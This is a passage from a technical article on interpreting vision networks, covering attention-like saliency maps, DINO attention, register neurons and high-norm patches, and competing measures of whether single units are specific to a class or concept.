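where $f_k(x)$ is the activation of channel $k$ and $K$ is the number of channels. They enlarged the result to the size of the picture and compared it with eye-tracking records from CAT2000, a collection that ranges from fractals and line drawings to indoor and social scenes.

The comparison used two scores, AUC and NSS. AUC is roughly the chance that the map is higher at a point where people looked than at another point, so random guessing scores 0.5. NSS is the map's average height at the points where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean.

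| Map | AUC | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all channels | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| The same, with a centre bias added | 0.844 | 1.17 |
| The same, with centre bias and histogram matching | 0.834 | 1.68 |
| Itti-Koch (contrast in colour, orientation, intensity) | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| AIM (information maximisation) | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Judd model (trained on gaze) | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| DeepFix (deep network trained on gaze) | 0.87 | 2.28 |
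| SAM (deep network trained on gaze) | 0.88 | 2.38 |

The plain average beats the two models that use no gaze data, Itti-Koch and AIM, but does worse than the deep networks trained on gaze data. The comparison lacks a baseline map that marks only the centre, a serious omission because adding a centre bias raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.844.

Another model in the same study is a rough substitute. It simulates eye movements that start near the centre and drift towards sharp changes in brightness, and it uses no information about objects. With 199 simulated runs per picture and some blurring, it reached an AUC of 0.838 and an NSS of 1.81, better than the plain channel average on both scores. Adding the channel average raised the scores only to 0.843 and 1.82. With 10 runs the gain was larger, from 0.805 to 0.821 in AUC. Edges and a central starting point therefore seem to account for most of what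 the channel average predicts about gaze.

Even a perfect match with gaze would be weak evidence about single units, because an average over specific units can look attention-like. Suppose a layer has 1,000 channels, and each responds to a different class with the value 5 at the object's location and 0 elsewhere. A dog in the upper left activates one channel, so the average is 0.005 there and 0 everywhere else. A bus in the lower right activates a different channel and raises the average there by the same amount. The average meets all three conditions even though every channel fails condition 1. A layer with one attention-like channel and 999 inactive ones would produce the same average map.

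There is even some reason to think that the specific units do much of the work. Replacing the equal weights $1/K$ with the classifier's own weights for a class $c$ gives a class activation map,

$$M_c(x)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x),$$

which researchers use to locate objects of that class. If every channel followed one shared map $s(x)$, so that $f_k(x)=a_k s(x)$, then $M_c(x)$ would be $s(x)$ multiplied by a constant. In a picture of a dog beside a bus, the dog map and the bus map would have the same shape, and neither could tell the two apart. The method depends on channels that differ in what they respond to.

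### DINO's attention maps

Vision transformers produce a second kind of map that seems to follow objects. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method that trains a network without labels. DINO uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives large crops of a picture, and the student also receives small ones that cover less than about half of it. Training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another, so the student learns to produce much the same output from a small crop as the teacher does from a large one. This probably favours information about the picture's main subject.

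After this training, Caron and colleagues mapped the last layer's attention weights between the CLS token and each patch. The regions with high weights outlined the objects, although the training had included no labels for the objects or their locations. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites results on the PASCAL dataset, where masks made from DINO's attention had an overlap (IoU) of 45.9% with hand-drawn object outlines, compared with 27.3% for a transformer trained with labels.

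*Teaching Matters* (2022) found overlap comparable to DINO's in three other networks trained without labels (MoCo, MAE and BEiT), and much worse overlap in the later layers of CLIP and a model trained with labels.

The maps also don't depend much on which patch the query comes from. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) used a patch in the middle of the picture as the query and found that DINO's attention marked the foreground whether that patch lay on the object or on the background. If attention only grouped similar patches, a background query would link to other background patches instead. This independence from the query does not hold for transformers in general. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plotted queries and keys from many pictures together and found heads in a standard vision transformer that grouped patches by hue and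 brightness.

Dallain and colleagues give better evidence that DINO's maps do more than favour the centre. In their test with the small squares, ResNet-50 was more accurate on squares picked by DINO's attention than on squares from the centre or those picked by GBVS or UNISAL, a deep network trained on human gaze. They also had DINO classify pictures from a growing set of revealed regions, and its accuracy was about 5% higher when its own attention maps chose the regions than when either saliency model did. Maps from DINO's first layer did worse than random choice, and most of the improvement came by soon after the third layer.

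UNISAL predicts human gaze better than DINO's maps do, so the places that help recognition differ somewhat from the places where people look. The comparison favours DINO somewhat, since it was trained on ImageNet, while UNISAL used ImageNet only to prepare its first layers. The study's maps take the highest value across all heads at each position, so they have the same problem as the channel average. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, different DINO heads respond to different regions of a picture, so a combined map can cover an object that no single head covers.

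### Why an attention weight is not an activation

A map of attention weights looks like a neuron's activation map, but the weights from one token always add up to one. More weight on one patch therefore means less on the others, as Dallain and colleagues point out.

Suppose the CLS token's raw score is 3 for six patches on a dog and 0 for the other 190 patches and for itself. After the softmax, each dog patch has the weight

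$$\frac{e^3}{6e^3+191}\approx 0.064 .$$

If a second dog covers six more patches with the same score, the weight of each patch on the first dog drops to 0.047, although the first dog hasn't changed. If both dogs are removed, every token has weight 0.005, and the weights still sum to one.

A neuron in a feed-forward layer has no such fixed total to divide among patches, because the layer processes each patch separately. The neuron can activate strongly on two dogs at once or be zero across the whole image. Other patches affect its activation at a given patch only through earlier attention layers.

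Condition 3 therefore needs care when applied to attention maps. When the object disappears, only the raw weight at its former location can fall, since the total weight cannot. A map stretched to full brightness for display will show a peak whether the image contains a dog or just an empty lawn. Raising all scores equally also leaves the softmax output unchanged, as Yeh and colleagues show, so a head with high scores on every patch and a head with low scores on every patch can yield identical maps.

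### Strong activity on empty patches

In many transformers the attention map has bright spots where the picture shows nothing of interest. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to patches whose vectors have an unusually large norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had norms below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm patches appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in models of size Large and above.

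They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, typically uniform background, and more often near the image border than in the centre. Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on single patches to find out what information each patch held.

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
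| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

A high-norm patch of empty sky thus holds little information about its own location but a good deal about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. The researchers suggest that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image.

To fix this, they retrained the models with registers, extra tokens that belong to no part of the picture. The high norms then appeared in the registers instead of the patches. With DINOv2's features, LOST, an algorithm that finds a main object by comparing patches, located objects correctly in 55.4% of pictures on the VOC 2007 dataset, up from 35.3%. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Later designs have adopted registers. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four in every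 model and reports that they suppress background spots in the attention maps.

The cut-off for "high" matters for these patches, as it does for units. Darcet and colleagues chose a cut-off of 150 because the norms in DINOv2 form two separate groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. Under that rule every model has outliers, including the original DINO, in which Darcet and colleagues found no separate high-norm group.

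High-norm patches are probably not the only reason that DINOv2 is worse than DINO at finding objects. Lin and colleagues tested the Small and Base versions of DINOv2, in which Darcet and colleagues saw no such patches, with TokenCut, another algorithm that groups patches by the similarity of their keys. TokenCut located objects in 40.7% of the VOC 2007 pictures with the Small version and 47.7% with the Base version. When the researchers scaled down the directions that form patterns on white noise, the scores rose to 63.4% and 65.4%. In their controlled training runs, those patterns stayed strong to the last block only if the network was also trained to predict the features of hidden patches, which is part of DINOv2's training but not DINO's.

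These results concern similarities between keys, so they do not rule out good attention maps. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports that DINOv2's attention maps gave better object masks than those of CLIP and the label-trained DeiT III. It also reports that background spots harmed the masks more in CLIP and DeiT III than in DINOv2.

### Register neurons

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the units that create the high-norm patches. They worked mainly with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and measured norms after every attention and feed-forward layer on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The mechanism they describe runs as follows:

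1. On a few patches, a small set of feed-forward neurons takes high values, while the same neurons stay near zero on the remaining patches. In layer 6, fewer than ten neurons do this consistently across pictures.
2. Each feed-forward neuron has a fixed list of output weights. The layer multiplies that list by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the patch's numbers.
3. The output weights of these neurons are large in the same few entries, such as 408 and 579, so the patch's numbers become very large there and its norm jumps.
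4. In the following layers the CLS token's attention concentrates on these patches, which produces the bright spots.

Jiang and colleagues call these units register neurons. To find them automatically, they averaged the activation of each neuron in the layers up to the jump over all high-norm positions, and kept the ten neurons with the highest averages. In the large version of DINOv2, where the jump comes at layer 17, they kept 45.

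To test whether these neurons cause the high norms, the researchers edited their activations. They copied each register neuron's highest value in the picture to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero on all other patches. The high norm and the CLS token's attention moved to the chosen patch. By choosing several patches, the researchers arranged the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when those neurons received the register neurons' high values. The effect therefore requires both a large activation and output weights that point in the right direction.

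The researchers then moved the activity out of the image entirely and into one extra token that started as a list of zeros. This required no retraining.

| Model and measure | Original | Activity moved to an extra token |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy without further training | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| OpenCLIP, overlap of attention map with object (mean IoU) | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| OpenCLIP, pixels correctly marked as object or background | 76.0% | 74.2% |
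| DINOv2, overlap of attention map with object (mean IoU) | 38.3 | 38.9 |
| DINOv2, objects located by LOST on VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| OpenCLIP, objects located by LOST on VOC 2007 | 30.8% | 30.9% |

DINOv2's large gain in object finding brings it close to a model trained with registers (56.2% in the same test). OpenCLIP hardly gains on that test because LOST used its value vectors, which already filter out most of the spots.

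Moving the register neurons' activity onto part of an image can also hide that part from the network. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has the name of something else written on it. In one test set, this writing fooled it on 50.5% of images. Moving the activity onto the patches with the writing reduced the rate to 7.5%, about the same as covering the writing in the image itself (7.6%).

Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their activity, cut OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Giving each attention head one fixed extra key and value, averaged over 1,000 pictures, restored all of the lost accuracy. Because these additions are the same for every picture, the network evidently needs the strong activations as a constant input to its attention layers. Any information the high-norm patches store about a particular picture, as in the aircraft test, seems unnecessary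 for this classification task.

Register neurons are strong, generic and important to the network, but they are not attention-like. They would look active on pictures of dogs, buses and birds when pooled by their maximum, which satisfies condition 1. But their peaks lie on patches that resemble their surroundings, so they should fail condition 2. An emptier picture has more such patches, so they should also fail condition 3. They also differ from a unit that simply detects plain backgrounds, because only a few of the plain patches in a picture activate them.

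Jiang and colleagues describe register neurons' role as independent of the image and say that correlating activations with image features cannot reveal it. They are right about the role but overstate the case for the activations, because high-norm patches tend to lie in uniform areas near the border. An automatic labelling method could well find a correlation and call a register neuron "sky" or "wall". The experiments moved the neurons' activity but not the objects, so it remains untested whether the activity shifts to another plain patch when an object covers the first one.

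## What makes a unit specific to a class or a concept

A unit is specific if its response depends heavily on what the picture shows. Researchers disagree about how heavily, and they have used at least six measures of varying strictness. A unit counts as specific under the strictest measure if its activity could replace the class label, and under the loosest if the classifier gives it a large weight for the class.

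In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several of these measures to the same units. Their main network was AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones (fc6, fc7 and fc8). A unit in a fully connected layer gives one number for the whole picture, so it needs no pooling. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and analysed 5,210 units in the last three layers before the output.

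### Complete separation

Write $a(x)$ for a unit's activation on picture $x$, and $C$ for the pictures of one class. The unit separates the class completely if

$$\min_{x\in C} a(x)\;>\;\max_{x\notin C} a(x).$$

If a unit's lowest activation for images of a class is higher than its highest activation for any other image, any threshold between the two values gives a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. Psychologists call such a unit a grandmother cell, after the idea of a nerve cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

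Gale and colleagues found no such unit in AlexNet's hidden layers. But Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had earlier found units that completely separated one letter or word from all others in small recurrent networks that had learned to hold several words in memory at once.

A graded version measures the share of the class's pictures that activate the unit more than every picture from every other class. The highest score in AlexNet was 8%, for an fc7 unit and the Monarch butterfly class, so at least one picture from another class activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. A single odd picture among some 720,000 can sharply lower this score, so Gale and colleagues also tried a version that lets 5% of the pictures above the threshold come from other classes, and they found a similar pattern.

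### Precision among the top pictures

Complete separation takes every picture into account. A much more common test looks only at the pictures that activate the unit most. If $T_{60}$ is the set of the 60 highest pictures, the score is

$$P_{60}=\frac{|T_{60}\cap C|}{60}.$$

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used this test on two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on objects and the other on scenes. They showed paid workers the 60 pictures, cropped to the region that drove the unit. The workers named a common theme and marked any pictures that did not fit it. To catch careless answers, the researchers mixed in three pictures on which the unit had strongly negative values. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the researchers included only these in their count of what units respond to.

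The workers could name any theme, including "blue" or "vertical lines". Gale and colleagues approximated the test by taking the most common ImageNet class among the top 60 images. This version is harder to pass. A unit for dog faces could score 100% with human raters and much less with ImageNet's labels, because each breed is a separate class.

Both versions are strict about false alarms but don't count most misses. The Monarch class has 1,241 correctly classified pictures, so even a perfect score covers only 60 of them, or 4.8%.

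### Informedness

Informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, gives equal weight to misses and false alarms:

$$J=h-f .$$

Gale and colleagues computed informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, for every class at every threshold and kept each unit's highest value. The best unit scored 0.91, for monarch butterflies, so its hit rate was at least 91% and its false-alarm rate at most 9%.

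Some researchers instead of $J$ report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of other pictures on which the unit is inactive. It equals $(1+J)/2$, so it is the same measure on a different scale. A unit that responds at random scores 50%.

### Class-conditional mean selectivity

This measure needs no threshold. Let $m_1$ be the unit's average activation on the class with the highest average, and $m_2$ its average on all other pictures. Then

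$$S=\frac{m_1-m_2}{m_1+m_2}.$$

Ari Morcos and colleagues used $S$ in 2018 under the name CCMAS. For a unit whose values are never negative, $S$ runs from 0, when the averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ are equal, to 1, when all the activity falls on one class. A score of 0.9 means that $m_1$ is 19 times $m_2$.

This measure makes many more AlexNet units look specific than precision does. Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues analysed in fc7, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 of them had a precision above 0.9 among their top pictures.

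A mostly silent unit can easily get a high score. Suppose a unit has the value 5 on one picture from a class of 100 and zero on everything else. Its mean activation is then 0.05 on the class ($m_1$) and zero on all other pictures ($m_2$), so its score $S$ is 1, even though it doesn't respond to 99% of the class. Gale and colleagues constructed a case like this to show the problem.

The weakness becomes clearer for a unit that has the same value whenever it is active. Its averages are then proportional to its hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the formula becomes

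$$S=\frac{h-f}{h+f}.$$

The numerator is informedness, and dividing by $h+f$ removes the penalty for rarely being active. A hypothetical unit active on 5% of a class and 0.2% of other images scores 0.92 by this formula, although its informedness is only 0.05.

Real units show the same gap. The fc6 unit with the highest mean selectivity scored 0.93 for its class, but only 1 of its top 100 pictures came from that class. The top fc7 unit scored 0.94, and 11 of its top 100 pictures came from its class.

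A unit can score high for one class and nearly as high for another. In fc7, units scored an average of 0.848 for their best class and 0.831 for their second best. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top pictures was "orangutan".

The formula can also understate how specific a unit is. A unit that averages 0.9 on one class and 0.8 on every other scores only 0.06, even if all of its highest activations fall on that class. The formula also works poorly for ordinary transformer neurons, which can take negative values. The two averages may then nearly cancel in the denominator, and the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

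### Overlap with labelled regions

The measures so far compare a unit with labels for whole pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each channel's map with labels for individual pixels. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures in which people or programs had marked objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The procedure for one channel runs as follows:

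1. Record its activation at every position in every picture, and set the threshold so that 0.5% of the values exceed it.
2. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the picture, and call the region above the threshold $M(x)$.
3. For each concept, compare that region with the pixels $L_c(x)$ that carry the concept's label, adding up over all relevant pictures:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

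4. Give the channel the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

The cut-off is low. If the active region and the concept each cover 0.5% of all pixels, the channel passes with as little as 7.7% of its active region on the concept. That is still well above the 0.5% expected from random placement.

A fixed threshold also puts large concepts at a disadvantage. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, a region that covers 0.5% cannot reach an overlap of 0.04 with it, even when the region lies entirely inside the concept. A unit that detects sky perfectly might therefore get no label. A unit that responds only to the noses of airplanes would also score lower, because most of each airplane lies outside its active region.

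*Network Dissection* contains good evidence that the cut-off picks out something real. The researchers replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them that together carried the same information. The number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. If almost any mixture of channels could pass the cut-off, that number should have stayed about the same.

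### Weight to a class output

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation maps described earlier. The method requires a network that pools each channel of its last convolutional layer into one number $F_k$ and passes these numbers straight to the classifier. The score for class $c$ is

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F_k ,$$

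where $w_k^c$ is the weight from channel $k$ to that class. The researchers ranked the channels by this weight and called those at the top the class-specific units of the class. For the Lakeland terrier, a breed of dog, they included one unit for dog faces and another for body fur. For "living room" they included units for sofas, tables and fireplaces.

"Class-specific" here means important to the class. A fur unit may well have large weights for many long-haired breeds, in which case its activity would be poor evidence for a Lakeland terrier in particular.

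The ranking can also favor generic units. A unit with a weight of 2 for all 1,000 classes could rank near the top for each of them without affecting any answer, because it raises all the class scores equally and the softmax cancels such a shift, as it does for attention scores. Subtracting the unit's average weight over all classes would fix this, but the ranking would still ignore how active the unit is. A large weight contributes little if the unit is nearly always zero.

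### A butterfly unit in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues found that units that scored high on one measure often did not score high on another. The correlation was 0.38 between top-picture precision and mean selectivity, and about 0.15 between maximum informedness and either of those two. The measures can give very different results for the same unit, as they do for unit 1199 in layer fc6.

Of this unit's top 60 pictures, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. Its mean selectivity for Monarchs is 0.92 and its maximum informedness is 0.82. It is a Monarch detector by the 75% criterion for top pictures, but those pictures include only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs, a hit rate of 5%.

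We can calculate the rates at a threshold of zero from counts in one of the paper's captions. The unit's activation is exactly zero on 72 Monarchs and it is active on the other 1,169, a hit rate of 94%. It is active on 121,586 pictures in total, 120,417 of which are not Monarchs, and at zero on 596,734. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 17%, and the precision is 1,169 / 121,586, or about 1%.

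These counts add up to 718,320 pictures, 3,216 fewer than the 721,536 the paper reports. The gap hardly affects the false-alarm rate, which stays between 16.7% and 17.2% whether or not the missing pictures activated the unit.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation above zero | 94% | 17% | 1% | 0.77 |
| Best threshold for informedness | 82–94% | 0–12% | at least 1.3% | 0.82 |
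| Top 60 pictures | 5% | 0.0001% | 98% | 0.05 |

The ranges in the middle row follow from the informedness of 0.82, since raising a threshold cannot raise the hit rate.

Gale and colleagues state that more than 99% of the pictures above the best threshold were false alarms. They call this figure a false-alarm rate, but it is one minus precision. The usual false-alarm rate cannot exceed 18% when informedness is 0.82. The distinction matters because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the pictures. If they made up half, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate at the zero threshold would give a precision of 85% instead of 1%.

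The figure of 99% also seems slightly too high. Based on the unit's counts, it can be at most about 98.7% at the best threshold, and it reaches 99% only at the zero threshold. The paper makes the same claim about the unit with an informedness of 0.91, for which the limit is about 98%. These corrections are too small to affect the argument.

The strength of the responses is better evidence that the unit is specific to Monarchs. Monarchs activate it at 39.2 on average, and a mean selectivity of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for all other pictures. Only 17% of those other pictures activate it at all, so the ones that do must average about 10. Monarchs therefore activate the unit about four times as strongly, on average, as the other pictures that activate it.

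Other butterflies cannot account for most of the false alarms. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training pictures per class, so 120,417 pictures must come from at least 93 classes. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that occur more often in Monarchs than in other classes. That seems right, and it means the unit is at most specific to a concept that nobody has identified.

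### The dispute over "detectors"

A second study from the same year seems to reach the opposite conclusion. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The study used an updated form of *Network Dissection*, with the activation threshold set so that 1% of positions exceed it and a second network to mark the objects. In the last convolutional layer, it found units that matched 51 kinds of object, although the training labels named only scenes.

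Their main example is unit 150, which matched airplanes with an overlap of 9.0%. Several of the training scenes relate to flying, such as "airfield" and "hangar", but the pictures were not labeled for whether they contained an airplane. The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, which was not used to train the network. They counted the unit as active when its peak exceeded 23.4, and this separated the classes "airliner" and "warplane" from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

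Unit 150 has an informedness of 0.71, lower than the 0.82 of the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues refuse to call a detector. The comparison somewhat favours the butterfly unit, because its 0.82 is the best value over all classes and thresholds and was measured on training pictures that the network classified correctly, whereas unit 150 was tested on an unfamiliar collection. Even so, the two units are of broadly similar quality.

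Unit 150 would also have low precision, the measure that Gale and colleagues stress. Two classes out of 1,000 make up about 0.2% of ImageNet. If the unit's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, both are 14.4%, and its precision on the whole of ImageNet is about 1.2%. On a set that is half airplanes, its precision would be 86%.

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of standard is a question of terminology. They suggest that "detector" might reasonably apply to a unit if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. It is unclear whether the second condition compares numbers of pictures or rates, and the result depends on which is meant. If it compares numbers, the butterfly unit fails at the zero threshold, with 1,169 hits against 120,417 false alarms, and a unit for Monarchs could pass only with a false-alarm rate below about 0.17%. If it compares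 rates, the butterfly unit passes easily, with 94% against 17%, but so would a unit active on every picture of a class and on 91% of the rest.

The argument for the stricter use of "detector" is that someone who hears that a network contains a Monarch detector will probably expect its activity to indicate a Monarch. On ImageNet, about 99 in 100 images that activate the unit show something else. The unit also does not activate at all on 72 Monarch images. Gale and colleagues point out that the 98% precision hides both facts.

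Bau and colleagues can answer that the low precision is mostly due to how rare airplanes are in ImageNet. The unit contributes the gap between its two rates, which for unit 150 is large on pictures from outside the training set. They also have evidence from removing units that the network relies on such units to recognise particular scenes, which no selectivity score could show.

Gale and colleagues also used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses, to test units that *Network Dissection* had labelled "bus". The table shows five of these units. Here a unit is active if its value is above zero.

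| Network and unit | Overlap (IoU) | Active on buses | Active on other pictures | Buses in top 100 | Mean selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes, unit 191 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 63.9% | 45 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, scenes, unit 131 | 0.04 | 93.7% | 22.3% | 8 | 0.80 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes, unit 824 | 0.17 | 100% | 91.4% | 27 | 0.55 |
| GoogLeNet, objects, unit 494 | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 | 0.52 |
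| GoogLeNet, objects, unit 582 | 0.08 | 100% | 83.4% | 58 | 0.70 |

Unit 494 had the highest overlap with buses in its network, but none of its top 100 pictures showed one. This is stronger evidence against a label than the butterfly unit's low precision, because the label fails even at a strict threshold. The high rates of activity on other pictures are weaker evidence. *Network Dissection* counts only a unit's highest values, so activity just above zero does not contradict its labels. Unit 191 averages 131.9 on buses and 16.1 on other pictures, and a higher threshold would probably separate the two much better.

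Reporting each unit's hit rate, false-alarm rate and threshold resolves most of the dispute. The butterfly unit and unit 150 both carry a good deal of information about a category, but neither could serve as its label in a collection where the category is rare. Calling them "detectors" is misleading, at least without those figures.

### Classes and concepts

In the strict sense, a unit is class-specific if its concept is a single class. It is concept-specific if it responds selectively to one describable property, which several classes may share. Zhou and colleagues' fur unit for the Lakeland terrier is concept-specific.

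*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two sparse features are active in different classes, which shows how to tell a specific unit from a generic one. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the CLS token of CLIP. For each picture, the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of its 3,072 features (64 or 256, depending on the version of CLIP) and sets the rest to zero, so an average feature is active on about 2% or 8% of pictures. Using a standard collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, they listed how often each of the two features was active in the ten classes where it was active most often.

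| Feature 511 | Active on | Feature 3067 | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western gull | 96.7% | Ringed kingfisher | 60.0% |
| Glaucous-winged gull | 96.6% | White-breasted kingfisher | 40.0% |
| Heermann's gull | 93.3% | Belted kingfisher | 30.0% |
| California gull | 90.0% | Scissor-tailed flycatcher | 23.3% |
| Herring gull | 83.3% | Green kingfisher | 16.7% |
| Mallard | 76.7% | Laysan albatross | 13.3% |
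| Least tern | 76.7% | Frigatebird | 10.0% |

Besides the rows shown, the full list for feature 511 includes the ivory gull, the ring-billed gull and the red-legged kittiwake. The feature is active on 29 of 30 Western gulls, so anyone who looked only at that class might call it a Western gull unit. But it is active on 244 pictures across the ten listed classes, so the precision of that label is at most 12%. The label "gull" fits much better, since it covers 181 of the 244 pictures.

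Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the shared property as grey upper parts with white underparts, and report almost no activity on buntings, warblers and hummingbirds. They present the feature as class-specific, which is true only if all gulls and similar seabirds count as one class; by the strict definition, it is concept-specific.

The concept the feature represents is less certain. Besides the mallard, which is a duck, the feature is active on 53% of horned puffins and 40% of white pelicans. All of these birds live on or near water, so open water or sky behind the bird could explain part of the pattern. The researchers based their description on annotations of the birds' appearance, which would not reveal an effect of the background.

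They describe feature 3067 as an attribute that cuts across classes, a white throat with a dark eye region. The rates support this less well than the description suggests. The three highest classes are all kingfishers, and kingfishers account for about two thirds of the activations in the listed classes, not far below gulls' share for feature 511. The list also includes pelagic cormorants, which are almost entirely dark.

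The two features differ most clearly in their hit rates. Feature 3067 misses 40% of even its best class, so it cannot reliably indicate any of the listed species. It may respond to an attribute that is visible only in some poses, or its description may name the wrong concept. A direct test would compare how often the feature is active on birds with and without a white throat. The bird collection has the annotations for this test, but Chatzoudis and colleagues report rates only by species.

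### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed how 19 studies scored labels for units. Studies were still using precision among the highest activations, usually judged by people, and the hit rate, measured on artificially generated images, in 2025. They used the overlap score at least into 2024. The list also includes the plain difference $m_1-m_2$, used in studies from 2023 and 2024, but not complete separation or the mean selectivity formula.

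The researchers also compared the measures on units whose meaning was already known, such as output units, each of which stands for one class. They used each measure to score every unit against every label, then checked how reliably the correct pairs ranked highest. A perfect measure would get 1, and guessing would get close to 0. Correlation between activation and label did best at 0.88, followed by IoU and informedness at 0.81, the difference in means at 0.70, and precision among the highest activations at 0.67. On this evidence, one of the most popular tests is among the weaker ones, and IoU is still worth using with a suitable threshold.

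Newer work tends to keep using a neuron's most activating pictures but change how they are judged. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, to classify from these pictures whether a neuron responds to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. The researchers ran this on random sets of 100 neurons in five separate trials, and checked the method with a prediction task on pictures the model had not been shown.

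This makes it practical to judge many more neurons, and the prediction task guards against labels that fit only the chosen pictures. It still misses what any test based on top pictures would miss. The method could also misclassify an attention-like unit. Its top pictures might show a dog, a bus and a chair, and a judge could easily conclude that the unit responds to several unrelated features when it is responding to the one thing all three pictures have in common.

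## Choosing control categories and reading the results

To tell whether a unit responds to objects in general or to several unrelated features, it helps to write down the plausible explanations and then show the unit pictures for which they predict different responses. A category of pictures chosen for this purpose is a control category. Looking at more of the pictures that activate the unit most helps less and may not settle the question.

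### Four units with the same hit rate

The figures below are invented and show the percentage of pictures in each category that activate a unit. The plain textures are close-ups of surfaces such as plaster, sand, carpet and fur, which fill the frame and show no object.

| Unit | Dogs | Cats | Cars | Chairs | Plain textures | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 88 | 91 | 89 | 12 | attention-like |
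| Q | 90 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 3 | leans towards dogs |
| R | 90 | 89 | 5 | 6 | 40 | fur |
| S | 90 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 92 | always-on |

All four units have a hit rate of 90% for dogs, so dog pictures alone cannot tell them apart.

Unit P is active on about nine in ten pictures of any object and on few textures, as an attention-like unit would be. But plaster and sand also lack strong outlines, so P could be an edge unit. Testing textures with strong edges, such as gravel or brick, would help distinguish the two. If P is active on most of those too, it is more likely an edge unit. P also needs the tests with moved and missing objects, because the table doesn't show where in the picture P is active.

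Unit Q is active 22.5 times as often on dogs as on cars, but only 3 times as often as on cats. It may respond to something that dogs have more often than cats, such as a long muzzle, or to something that often appears with dogs, such as a lead or a lawn. Images of foxes and goats would test the muzzle explanation, and images of dogs indoors would test the lawn explanation.

Unit R responds similarly to dogs and cats. A unit for four-legged animals would do the same, but it should be inactive on textures, and R is active on 40% of them. R may instead respond to fur, which can be checked by sorting the textures by type. If so, it should be active on nearly all the close-ups of fur, perhaps on some carpets, and on almost no plaster. It should also be active on fur coats and inactive on hairless cats.

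Unit S is active on everything at this threshold. Testing it on blank images and white noise would show whether it responds without a scene. The raw activations matter too, because S may look always-on only because the threshold is low. If it averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else, a threshold of 5 could make it look selective, like Q.

These interpretations depend on having all four control categories. With only cars and chairs as controls, Q and R look almost equally good as dog units, with an informedness of 0.855 and 0.845. With only cats as controls, Q's informedness is 0.60 and R's is 0.01. Without the textures, P and S are indistinguishable. Averaging the four control categories also hides the differences between them. R's average false-alarm rate is 35%, but a unit active on about a third of the images in every category would have a similar average.

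### What each control can rule out

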